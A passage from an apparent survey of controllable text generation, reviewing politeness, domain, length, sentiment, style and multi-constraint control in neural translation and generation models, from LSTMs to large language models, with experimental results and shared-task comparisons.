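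Matching the reference's form of address gains 3.2 BLEU points, which is large for a change that doesn't affect the meaning. The gain is large because a different form of address breaks several of the word sequences that BLEU counts. For "Give me the telephone!", the reference was *Gib mir das Telefon!* and the polite output was *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!*, which is correct but scores only 51%. The 3.2-point gain assumes that the user always knows which form the human translator chose.

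A second test used 2,000 random subtitles, most of which don't address anyone. Without a token, 1,385 outputs were neutral, compared with 1,386 with the polite token and 1,365 with the informal one. The tokens hardly ever introduced an address pronoun where none belonged, which was the purpose of the random marks.

In *One Source, Two Targets*, Xu and Yvon (2021) later trained a transformer on the same subtitles and repeated the test on sentences with "you". The tokens controlled its output about as well as they had the recurrent network's. Of 2,000 outputs, 1,518 were polite with the polite token and 1,978 were informal with the informal one. Without a token, 1,914 were neutral, and BLEU fell to 17.7, lower than with either token. A network would behave this way if only labelled sentences had carried tokens in training, but Xu and Yvon do not describe how they marked theirs.

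### Soft and hard constraints

Sennrich and colleagues' network translated "You foolish boy" as *Du dummer Junge* with either politeness token. People seldom call someone a foolish boy in polite German, so the source words are strong evidence for *du*. The polite token raises the odds of the polite form, but not by enough to outweigh that evidence, just as Li and colleagues' speaker vector could not always outweigh the general preference for "England".

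A side constraint is therefore a soft constraint, which shifts probabilities but can be outweighed. A hard constraint rules out every output that violates it, for example by setting the probability of *du* to zero, but the decoder then has to choose among the remaining words even if none of them fits. The soft constraint arguably gave the better translation of "You foolish boy", but it is less suitable when a single violation matters, as in a letter to a customer.

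### The same token for language and subject

Within months, *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used a token at the start of the source sentence to choose the target language, and cited the politeness token as a similar device with a different purpose. One network could learn many language pairs at once. The token also worked for pairs missing from the training data, but less reliably. A network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.6 BLEU on Portuguese to Spanish, or 24.8 when the training data also covered the reverse directions. Translating in two steps through English scored 30.9. From Spanish to Japanese, which are much less alike, direct translation scored 9.1, against 18.0 through English. Researchers have since used similar labels for the quality of training text.

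A token for the subject area helped less. Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English-to-French network on texts from six areas, such as medicine, news and tourism. Adding one token per sentence raised BLEU in four areas and lowered it in two, compared with a network trained on the same texts without labels. Attaching the label to every source word raised BLEU in all six, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. In one example, a doctor will "administer" an injection. The unlabelled network translated the verb with a French phrase for being on the agenda, while the labelled one used a verb meaning "carry out".

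The gains are small, probably because the words of a sentence usually reveal its subject, whereas an English sentence often contains no clue to the German form of address. Jaech and Ostendorf likewise found, with Reddit forums and languages, that a label adds little when it is easy to guess from the text. But a wrong label can still do damage. Texts about information technology lost 10 to 14 BLEU points when Kobus and colleagues labeled them as belonging to another area.

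### Formality in large language models

Users can make the same request of a large language model in ordinary words. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to translate English into eight languages in either a formal or an informal register. The model used the requested register in 95.0% of the outputs that the test could score, where guessing would give 50%. The test scores only outputs that contain a listed formal or informal expression, so it leaves out many translations, especially into Japanese.

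The model could also infer the register from a description of the situation. When the prompt described an online forum where two people had just met, 89.8% of the Hindi translations were formal, but only 7.4% of the German ones were. Merx and colleagues had intended this scenario to call for formal language, but German speakers tend to use *du* with strangers online. After the researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference, descriptions alone produced the intended register in 93.1% of cases. Without any instruction, the model's German was formal in 78.0% of call-centre sentences but only 10.6% of casual chat, so the source text also affects the register.

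Further training can destroy this ability. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. Its translations improved slightly, but its accuracy on formality requests fell by more than 30 points to 56.1%, close to chance. Asked for a formal translation of "I am with you there", it used *usted* before fine-tuning and the informal *contigo* afterwards. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), formality control also got steadily worse as the number of training pairs grew to 1.4 million, even as general translation quality rose.

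Ordinary translation pairs contain no requests about formality, so the training loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to follow them. Scholz and colleagues tried to protect this ability by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for other tasks. The model kept nearly all of its general abilities but lost formality control. Adding 1,600 examples of controlled translation to the training data preserved most of that control, but formality accuracy was only 53.8% when the requests in those examples were worded differently from the test requests. The model had partly memorised the wording of the request, much as Sennrich and colleagues' network had learned the meaning of two particular tokens.

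### A request that runs down

The polite token means the same thing throughout a sentence, because each pronoun should be polite however many came before it. But what remains of a length request changes with every word. A request for 30 bytes leaves room for a short headline at the start, but only one short word after 25 bytes. (In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.) If the network receives a constant 30, it has to keep count in its hidden state to know when to stop. Wen and colleagues had solved a similar problem with dialogue slots by using a gate that uses up each slot.

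In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) cite Wen and colleagues' generator and Li and colleagues' persona model as the inspiration for their extra input. They trained LSTM encoder-decoders on 3.6 million news articles to write a headline from the first sentence. Human headlines in the data averaged 51 bytes, but an ordinary network's averaged 38, and users could not request longer or shorter ones.

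Their first method, LenEmb, gives the decoder an embedding of the number of bytes remaining, $l_t$, at every step. A program outside the network updates this number after each output word $y_t$:

$$l_1 = \text{length}, \qquad l_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; l_t - \mathrm{byte}(y_t)\big)$$

During training, the starting value is the length of the human-written headline, so the count reaches zero as the headline ends. The network learns to write the end-of-sentence marker when little or nothing remains, and to choose words that fit the remaining length.

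The other method, LenInit, supplies the length only once, through the starting value of the decoder's memory cell:

$$m_0 = b_c \times \text{length}$$

The vector $b_c$ is learned. The network then has to count by itself, and an LSTM is well suited to this because it can learn to subtract from a cell entry at every word.

The table goes word by word through a 30-byte headline that LenEmb generated about an outbreak in Turkey. The space before a word counts as part of the word. The middle column uses invented values to show how LenInit could count through the same words if one entry of $b_c$ were 0.1.

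| Bytes left (LenEmb) | Cell entry (LenInit) | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 | two |
| 27 | 2.7 | bird |
| 22 | 2.2 | flu |
| 18 | 1.8 | cases |
| 12 | 1.2 | in |
| 9 | 0.9 | turkey |
| 2 | 0.2 | (end of sentence) |

With nine bytes left, "turkey" fits but "eastern turkey" does not. LenEmb calculates its count by ordinary arithmetic, so the count is always exact, while LenInit's count depends on the gates. If the forget gate were 0.9 instead of 1, the entry holding the count would shrink by a tenth at each word, regardless of whether the word was as short as "in" or as long as "championships".

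### Training for length or enforcing it

Kikuchi and colleagues compared these two methods with two that impose a hard length constraint during generation without changing the trained network. One forbids the end-of-sentence marker until the headline reaches the limit, then replaces the last word with it. The other lets the network generate the marker but discards candidates that are too short or too long. In both, the network generates each word without any input about the remaining length.

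They tested all four on 500 articles with four human summaries each. The scores below are from ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an output shares with the human summaries. For a fair comparison, the two trained methods also had to stay within the limit.

| Method | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the end marker | 14.34 | 20.00 | 25.87 |
| Discard wrong lengths | 13.83 | 20.08 | 26.01 |
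| LenEmb | 14.23 | 20.78 | 26.73 |
| LenInit | 14.31 | 20.87 | 25.87 |

The trained methods tended to do better at 50 and 75 bytes, though by less than one point. At 75 bytes, LenInit did not lead in ROUGE-1 but was slightly ahead on two related scores, for shared word pairs and for the longest run of words in the same order. At 30 bytes, Kikuchi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of method. They suspect the training data lacked suitable examples. Its headlines were on average 30% as long as their source sentences, while a 30-byte limit required about 15%.

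The clearest benefit was control over length. For the outbreak story, the ordinary network's nine best candidates ranged from 32 to 57 bytes. With LenInit set to 30 bytes and no hard limit, the nine best ranged from 28 to 32. One of them, "two people fail bird flu virus", was exactly 30 bytes long but made no sense. LenEmb hit a 75-byte target exactly, but did so by mentioning the bird flu twice.

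Such padding and garbling were part of a wider trade-off between length accuracy and summary quality. In *Controllable Length Control Neural Encoder-Decoder via Reinforcement Learning*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2019) trained both methods on the same kind of headlines and requested 25, 45 or 65 characters. LenEmb typically missed the target by 0.97 characters and LenInit by 2.98, but LenInit had the higher ROUGE score at every length (42.1 against 40.0 at 45 characters). Asked for a 45-character headline about the footballer Thierry Henry possibly leaving Arsenal, LenEmb wrote "arsenal chairman fears henry 's fate of henry 's boots", which has exactly 45 characters, not counting spaces.

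Bian and colleagues then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded generated headlines for their ROUGE scores. LenInit's scores rose, but its typical error grew to 8.9 characters because the reward did not depend on length. When they withheld the extra reward from headlines more than four characters off target, the error stayed at 2.8, and the ROUGE score for short headlines still improved. As with formality after fine-tuning, control weakened when the training objective no longer depended on the controlled property.

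LenEmb has another weakness, which Takase and Okazaki (2019), in *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, set out to remove. It learns a separate vector for each number of bytes, so a length that rarely occurs in training gets a poorly trained vector, even if neighbouring lengths are common. Takase and Okazaki worked with a transformer, which has no memory cell and learns the order of words from a set of sine and cosine waves computed from each position. They replaced the position with the distance to the requested end:

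$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{position}}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the vector and $i$ selects a wave, from fast to slow. Neighbouring distances give similar vectors, so the network can handle lengths it has never seen. On 1,181 Japanese news articles, every headline had exactly the requested 10, 13 or 26 characters. Precision was nearly as good when the researchers removed all headlines of the requested length from the training data. Their decoder wrote one character at a time, which makes it easier to reach an exact length than writing whole words.

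### Length in large language models

Large language models can keep roughly to a length given in the prompt. In *BeLLMan* (2025), several models summarised 100 research papers at lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the requested length, and adding "exactly" to the request helped Gemma-3-27B considerably.

But they rarely hit an exact target. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench, a test with 10,800 requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested seven models on the LIFEBench requests for an exact length. With a plain instruction, none produced the exact length more than 5% of the time, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, missed by 22% on average. Newer models may well do better.

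Fine-tuning can remove even rough control over length. After Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation pairs, its translations were about equally long whether the prompt asked for a shorter translation, a longer one or neither.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of length. Like LenInit, a language model receives the length request only once, at the start, and gets no updates on how much length remains. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had three small open models estimate the length of their own texts, and the errors grew as the texts got longer. Llama 3.1 8B estimated length more accurately in words than in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and also kept to word limits better than to token limits.

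A countdown helps these models, as it helped the LSTM. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* also tested a prompt that makes the model write the number of remaining words into its output. The share of outputs with the exact target length rose to between 15% and 43%, depending on the model, and GPT-4.1's average error fell from 22% to 6%. For targets up to 256, four of the seven models hit the exact length more than 60% of the time.

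## 2017: Controlling several properties at once

A film review can be positive or negative, long or short, personal or detached, in almost any combination. The politeness and length generators of 2016 each let a user set one such property. Ficler and Goldberg tried to control six at once with an ordinary LSTM and a longer control input. They collected about a million reviews of 7,500 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes and split them into 2.77 million sentences. Nobody had to annotate these by hand, because a program labelled every sentence from the site's metadata or by a simple rule:

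| Property | Values | How the program chose the label |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | yes, no | Yes if the writer is a critic or holds the site's "super-reviewer" title |
| Personal voice | yes, no | Yes if the sentence contains "I" or "my" |
| Descriptive | yes, no | Yes if at least 35% of the words are adjectives |
| Length | up to 10, 11–20, 21–40 or over 40 words | Word count |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative, none | Rating of the whole review |
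| Theme | plot, acting, production, effects, other | The word list with the most matches in the sentence |

Each value has its own learned embedding of 20 numbers. At every step, the network receives the six embeddings for the requested values, joined to the 256 numbers that represent the latest word. The six embeddings act as biases that add up. The network therefore learns only 19 property embeddings, which a user can combine in 640 ways.

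### One model or many

The obvious alternative to conditioning is to train a separate, unconditioned language model on only the sentences that have the desired properties. Ficler and Goldberg did this for four sets of values, adding one property at a time. For example, the first model might train on impersonal sentences, the second on impersonal sentences that were also positive, and so on. They compared each model's perplexity with the conditional model's on matching test sentences.

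In two of the four series, the separate models did better at first, up to the second property in one and the third in the other. They still had plenty of text and could specialise in it. With more properties, each separate model had less training data, and the conditional model did better. If the 2.77 million sentences were spread evenly over the 640 combinations, each separate model would have only about 4,300 sentences.

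The six labels together improved perplexity only slightly, and a wrong label for personal voice raised it far more than a wrong sentiment label. Flipping either of the other two labels tested had an effect in between, raising perplexity from 23.3 to 27.2 for descriptiveness and to 25.0 for professional style. By this measure the network barely used the sentiment label, but tests on generated sentences gave a different result.

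### Who checks the label?

Ficler and Goldberg had the network generate sentences for every combination of properties in their development data. They could check most properties automatically with the labelling rules. For professional style and sentiment, they showed pairs of generated sentences to five online judges and took the majority answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Request | Checked by | Success rate |
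|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | Labelling rule | 100% |
| No personal voice | Labelling rule | 99.85% |
| Descriptive | Labelling rule | 85.7% |
| Not descriptive | Labelling rule | 96% |
| Theme | Labelling rule | 91.7% (effects) to 99.9% (other) |
| Professional or not | Judges | 72.1% of pairs |
| Positive or negative | Judges | 86.3% of pairs |
| Negative or neutral | Judges | 69.7% of pairs |
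| Positive or neutral | Judges | 63% of pairs |

Length control was good but not exact. Sentences requested at 11 to 20 words averaged 20.6 words, but only 2.6% fell outside the range by more than two words.

The scores from the labelling rules are circular. A program labels a sentence as personal because it contains "I" or "my", the network learns to write "I" or "my" when it receives that label, and the same program then checks for those words. The 100% score shows that the network learned the rule, but not that readers would find the sentences personal. The theme rule is even looser. Its list for effects includes "music" and "trailer", and one published example of a sentence about production gets that label because it calls the director "magical". Sennrich and colleagues' politeness counts had the same weakness, although a German pronoun is much better evidence of politeness than "director"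 is that a sentence is about film production.

The human scores don't have this problem, and they are lower. In many of the pairs where the judges failed to recognise the professional sentence, either sentence could have come from a critic. Some sentiment errors came from mixed opinions, such as a supposedly positive sentence that began "It's a shame that this film is not as good". Judges could still usually tell positive from negative, even though a wrong sentiment label had hardly affected perplexity.

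The researchers' method of selecting sentences probably raised all these scores. They generated 1,000 sentences for each combination and kept only the most probable, with 100 kept for the most common combination and proportionally fewer for rarer ones. A sentence that doesn't match its label tends to be improbable under that label, so this filter removes many failures. They also sampled words at a temperature of 0.6, which means dividing the word scores by 0.6 before the softmax. In the earlier example with a "negative" control input, this would lower the probability of "great" from 18% to 8%. Both choices are reasonable for a product, but the results don't show how often a sentence would match its labels without the filter or the lowered temperature.

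### Unseen combinations

Adding up separate embeddings lets a user request combinations that never occurred in training. To test this, Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot from the training data and retrained the network. The remaining data still included 336,567 sentences about the plot and 477,738 personal ones.

When they requested the missing combination, every generated sentence was personal and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% when the training data included the combination. Only about an eighth of the remaining training sentences were about plots, so the label clearly still had a strong effect. The test was harsh in that removing the combination trained the network to treat personal sentences as never mainly about the plot. But it was also easy, because a sentence can satisfy both rules by containing "I" and one word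 such as "story", and including one doesn't make it harder to include the other.

Later tests with transformers found that success on new combinations depends on the method. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) studied dialogue replies with a requested emotion and dialogue act. When a model received both as labels in front of the text, it produced the right act in 43.15% of cases for combinations it had seen and 33.50% for new ones. Accuracy on emotion fell less, from 71.27% to 67.34%. On dialogue acts, this model did better than one without such labels on familiar combinations but worse on new ones, which suggests that it had partly memorised the pairs. With the paper's own method, the drops were only 0.41 and 0.11 percentage points.

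*PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) held out combinations of topic and length. For example, training requests for sports news never mentioned a length, while those for business news did. A model trained on requests in ordinary English handled the missing combinations well. A method that adjusts word probabilities during generation did much worse and produced poor text. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods generally performed noticeably worse on combinations missing from training. They imitated this test during training by repeatedly making the model generalise to combinations it had not just practised. This improved results in 94.4% of cases, but by at most 3.64%.

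### A classifier inside the training loop

Ficler and Goldberg's network needs all six labels on every training sentence. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) avoided this requirement in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, controlling sentiment and tense without any text labelled for both.

Their generator is an LSTM that receives two vectors. The control input $c$ holds the requested sentiment and tense, and a second vector $z$ holds everything else about the sentence, such as its subject and wording. They learned $z$ with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a real sentence into a slightly random vector and the generator is trained to reconstruct the sentence from it. Training also keeps these vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so a user can draw a new $z$ from it and get a plausible sentence.

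For each property they trained a discriminator, a classifier that judges whether a sentence has the requested value. The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{VAE}} + \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_z L_z, \qquad L_c = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_D(c \mid \tilde{G}(z,c))\big]$$

$L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's loss. In $L_c$, $\tilde{G}(z,c)$ is a generated sentence and $q_D$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the requested value. Unlike cross-entropy, $L_c$ directly penalises the generator when its output does not match the control input. $L_z$ penalises the generator if the encoder cannot recover $z$ from the generated sentence, so changing the sentiment should leave the sentence's other properties unchanged. Both weights, $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_z$, were 0.1.

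A discriminator normally cannot send a training signal back through a generated sentence, because each word is a discrete choice. The researchers therefore gave it a blend of word embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the generator assigns 0.7 to "great" and 0.3 to "awful", the discriminator receives 0.7 of the first embedding plus 0.3 of the second. A small change in the probabilities then slightly changes the discriminator's output, and the generator can learn from that change. Lowering the temperature during training makes the blend more like a single word.

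Since each discriminator learns separately, it can have its own training data. Hu and colleagues used 1.4 million unlabelled film-review sentences of up to 15 words for general fluency, and far less labelled text. For tense, they had only a list of 5,250 words and phrases, such as "was" and "in the future". For sentiment, they tried three sources and measured how often a separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 30,000 generated sentences:

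| Labelled data for sentiment | Autoencoder without discriminators | With discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| 250 sentences | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| 2,700 single words | 66.0% | 70.1% |

The discriminators helped every time, by three to four percentage points. The classifier that scored the results is only 90% accurate on human sentences. If it also mislabels 10% of generated sentences, whichever label is correct, a measured 85.1% corresponds to a true rate of about 94%. But generated sentences are odder than human ones, so its error rate on them is unknown.

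The evidence for controlling both properties together consists of examples. Changing only the tense to future turned "i thought the movie was too bland" into "i guess the film will have been too bland". The term for $z$ also seems to work. With it, changing the sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine" into "the film is full of imagination". Without it, "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun", which no longer mentions the acting. Some attempts failed, such as "he 's a better actor than a standup" as the positive version of a complaint about an actor.

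Ficler and Goldberg objected that the method of Hu and colleagues did not appear to scale, since it handled short sentences and two properties, while theirs handled sentences of natural length and six properties without discriminators. Their point about simplicity is fair, but nobody ran the two methods on the same task. The 86.3% came from human judges comparing pairs and the 85.1% from a classifier scoring single sentences, so the two figures are not comparable. Hu and colleagues' method is the better choice when labels are scarce or exist only in separate collections.

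Incompatible tests remained a problem for years. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) point to three papers that each measured sentiment control with a different classifier and different test texts. They retested 12 later systems on shared data, averaging the outputs of three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. The results differed substantially from the published ones and were mostly worse.

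### A sentiment unit that nobody asked for

A recurrent network can also develop a usable control without labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte at a time. Training took about a month on four GPUs. They then looked for units that helped to classify reviews and found one whose value followed the sentiment of the text. This unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

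They also held the unit at 1 or −1 throughout generation. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. The unit evidently influenced what the network wrote next, and fixing it replaced the network's running estimate of the sentiment with the user's choice.

Why such a unit emerged is an open question. The researchers suggest that sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review.

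The evidence for control is a page of random samples, with no count of how many succeeded. Every negative sample contained something negative, but some also contained praise, including one that opened with "Great little item". The researchers suspect the praise comes from the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Ficler and Goldberg called the result intriguing but not a reliable way to build controllable generators. A model may not have a unit for politeness or length, but a labelled control input works for any property that someone can label. Researchers later steered large language models in a similar way, by shifting their internal values along chosen directions.

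### Style against accuracy

A film-review generator has no facts to convey, so it can write anything that fits its labels. A restaurant system must express every slot correctly, which is harder when it also has to follow a style. *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (Oraby, Reed et al., 2018) measured this conflict on restaurant descriptions in five personalities: agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, unconscientious and extravert.

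The training data had to express the same facts in every style, which human-written data rarely does. The researchers therefore generated 88,855 training descriptions with Personage, an older program that expresses personality through 36 settings. Some settings control how facts are joined into sentences, and others add expressions such as "you know", "I mean" or "oh god". The test was harder than the training data because 72% of test requests had seven or eight slots to express, compared with 7% of training requests.

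All three networks were LSTM encoder-decoders with attention. The first received no style input, the second received one token naming the personality, and the third received all 36 settings as zeros and ones. The table shows averages over the five personalities. The last row gives the correlation between the stylistic expressions in the outputs and those in Personage's text, where 1 is a perfect match.

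| Measure | No style input | Personality token | 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted slots per description | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Repeated slots per description | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Wrong values per description | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Match of stylistic expressions | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without a style input, the network was accurate but bland. The personality token restored some of the style but introduced more than one factual error per description. The 36 settings gave slightly more style and removed nearly all of those errors. A personality token allows a wide range of wordings, so the network has to work out a style while also conveying the facts. The settings specify the style in much more detail. However, the network with the settings also had an extra layer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the more detailed input.

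Human readers recognised some personalities much better than others. Five judges rated each description on a standard personality questionnaire, and a description passed if at least three rated the intended trait above its opposite. For the third network, 97% of conscientious and 80% of extravert descriptions passed, but only 50% of agreeable and 17% of unconscientious ones. Personage's own unconscientious descriptions passed 70% of the time, so the network lost much of that style in training.

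The researchers also gave a token-based network two personalities at once, a combination it had never seen in training. With "disagreeable" and "conscientious" together, it put facts in separate short sentences about two thirds as often as with "disagreeable" alone, and swore just over a third as often. The published example shows the blend but appears to get the restaurant's location wrong, placing it by the river when both single-personality versions of the same description place it in the city centre.

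Harrison, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG*, used the same data with a better-tuned encoder-decoder and found that style could be controlled with almost no loss of semantic accuracy. They also compared three ways to supply the style input: as tokens among the slots, attached to every slot, or as an extra input to the decoder at every word. Each cell gives the slot error rate, then BLEU in percent.

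| Style input | Tokens | Attached to slots | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality only | 0.0%, 49.0 | 0.2%, 48.1 | 0.9%, 49.1 |
| Personality and 36 settings | 0.4%, 55.3 | 10.3%, 52.3 | 1.4%, 56.0 |

The network with a single personality token made no slot errors, so the many errors of the earlier token-based network came largely from its implementation. The 36 settings raised the match of stylistic expressions from about 0.5 to over 0.9. They also increased slot errors wherever they entered the network, the opposite of what Oraby and colleagues had found. Controlling style therefore reduces accuracy only slightly in a good network, except when the settings are attached to every slot.

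Harrison and colleagues favour feeding the control input to the decoder when there is plenty of data, although this scored less than one BLEU point higher than the tokens. Where the input entered the network mattered more in a second task, which had about 15,000 training examples. In this task the control input asked for a contrast, as in "family friendly restaurant but the customer rating is low". The network has to find two contrasting facts, so it cannot rely on a fixed phrase. With ignored requests counted as failures, the tokens produced a valid contrast in about 65% of 500 cases, and each of the other two methods did so in about 77%.

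### Controls for grammar

"Disagreeable" and "professional" loosely summarize many small choices in writing. Gero, Kedzie and colleagues controlled those choices directly in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019). Scholars trying to determine who wrote a disputed text rely on common words such as pronouns and prepositions, which depend little on the text's subject. Gero and colleagues defined style as 17 counts of this kind, including the number of conjunctions, first-person pronouns, punctuation marks and subordinate clauses in a sentence.

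They took sentences from science fiction, philosophy and gothic novels, counted these features and removed the words on their lists. A recurrent encoder-decoder then learned to rebuild each sentence from the remaining words and the 17 counts. A user changes the style by keeping those words and changing the counts.

To test the controls, the researchers changed one count at a time by up to three. The output had exactly the requested number of conjunctions in 93.6% of cases, punctuation marks in 84.8%, and subordinate clauses in only 24.2%. Adding a conjunction takes one word from a short list, while adding a subordinate clause requires the network to reorganise the sentence. Only 9% to 24% of outputs, depending on the control, changed the requested feature and nothing else. Some of these extra changes are unavoidable, because adding an "I" to a sentence often means removing a "she".

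The next experiment tested whether setting the 17 counts could produce a recognisable genre. For each sentence, the network generated 16 versions with counts copied from real sentences in the target genre. A classifier without access to nouns, verbs or adjectives picked the best version and judged its genre. It assigned 84% of these versions to the intended genre, compared with 49% for a network that received only a genre label. When the network's own score was used to pick the version instead, the figures were 38% and 43%, so the advantage disappeared. The counts had made the 16 versions more varied, which gave the classifier more to choose from.

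Three doctoral students of English literature then read the transferred sentences. They had identified the genre of real sentences 80% to 88% of the time, but they named the intended genre of the generated ones only 17% to 24% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. They judged by content, and a sentence that mentions space looks like science fiction whatever its pronouns. Gero and colleagues call this the "vampires in space" problem. A classifier without access to content words had detected the style that these readers missed.

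### Many instructions at once

Users of large language models can list their requirements in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints at a time to measure what happens as the list grows. Typical constraints were to avoid a certain letter, write exactly three paragraphs or include a given word. Programs checked every answer. This is less circular than it was for the film reviews, because a program can directly count the three paragraphs the user asked for.

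On average, a model satisfied a given constraint 72% of the time when it was the only one. Each additional constraint multiplied this rate by about 0.92, so it fell to 40.7% with eight constraints. But the models satisfied all eight together only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, dropped below 50% at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva attributes the collapse mainly to multiplication. Within each model, failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances. To satisfy seven independent constraints half the time, a model has to satisfy each about 91% of the time. Multiplying the averages above gives too low a figure (40.7% to the eighth power is below 0.1%) because they combine very different models, and a few strong ones account for most of the full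 successes. For example, if one model satisfied each constraint 80% of the time and another never did, they would average 40% per constraint but satisfy all eight about 8% of the time.

In 2017, Ficler and Goldberg reported results for each property separately and did not count how many sentences matched all six requests. If each request had been met 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 53% of the sentences would have matched all six.

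Asking the models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their answers or try five times raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two. Performance fell twice as fast on structural constraints as on vocabulary constraints. Including a required word stayed comparatively easy, but the models did worse on anything that required counting throughout the text. Similarly, single words had been easier to control than whole clauses in the LSTMs of 2017 and 2019.

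Other tests also found that the number of instructions strongly affects performance. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave ten models up to ten instructions and could predict their performance from the count alone, with an error of about 10%, even for untested combinations. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop in performance for nearly all models above 15 constraints. Most models followed the first items on a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found that position had almost no effect, perhaps because the lists were shorter.

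Graded styles also interfere with each other, which multiplication cannot explain. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 11 to 14 billion weights for texts at five levels of a style, and had GPT-4.1 rank the results. They report the correlation between the requested and judged order, where 1 is perfect. When Gemma 3 12B wrote stories, its control over clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.29 once the prompt also set a varying level of politeness. For Qwen3 14B it fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Other pairs interfered much less. Qwen's control over formality in stories fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the prompt also set assertiveness. Some of the interference probably comes from language itself, since a polite sentence is often longer and less direct, even though clarity and politeness may be separate entries in a control vector.

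## 2017 to 2019: Shared tasks and human tests of control

Until 2017, most evidence for control came from the researchers who built the generator, and they usually chose the data and the measures too. In a shared task, organisers publish one dataset, invite anyone to submit a system, and score every system the same way. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports on one such task, the E2E NLG Challenge, in which systems generated restaurant descriptions. "End-to-end" means that the systems learned from pairs of slot lists and texts, without labels showing which words express which slot.

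### The E2E NLG Challenge

Crowdworkers wrote 51,426 descriptions for 6,039 slot lists, about ten times as many texts as in the restaurant data of Wen and colleagues. The lists were also longer, averaging 5.7 slots instead of 2.6. For a fifth of the data, the workers saw icons on a city map instead of a written list, because people tend to reuse the words of a list. Workers who saw the written slots produced phrases like "family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food", while one who saw the picture wrote "Serving low cost Japanese style cuisine, Loch Fyne caters for everyone".

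None of the test requests here occurred in training, even with restaurant names ignored, whereas most did in Wen and colleagues' data. The test requests were also longer, averaging 6.9 slots against 5.5 in training.

Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. The organisers had human judges evaluate 20 of these, along with the organisers' own system, TGen, an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention. Twelve of the 20 were encoder-decoders, two used the SC-LSTM, five used handwritten rules or templates, and one learned from data without a neural network. Some templates came from the training texts, with placeholders for the slot values.

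Judges ranked the outputs of five systems at a time for the same restaurant. They could see the slot list when ranking quality, but saw only the texts when ranking naturalness, which meant whether a native speaker could have written them. An algorithm combined these rankings into a range of likely ranks, between 1 and 21, for each system. The table also gives the share of outputs that expressed every slot correctly and added nothing, according to a pattern-matching program and to crowdworkers.

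| System | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Fully correct (program) | Fully correct (workers) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug: encoder-decoders with reranking | 1 | 2–3 | 91% | 74% | 0.662 |
| TUDA: handwritten templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% | 74% | 0.566 |
| TGen: encoder-decoder with reranking | 3–6 | 4–8 | 79% | 69% | 0.659 |
| ZHAW2: SC-LSTM | 6–8 | 13–17 | 76% | 69% | 0.600 |
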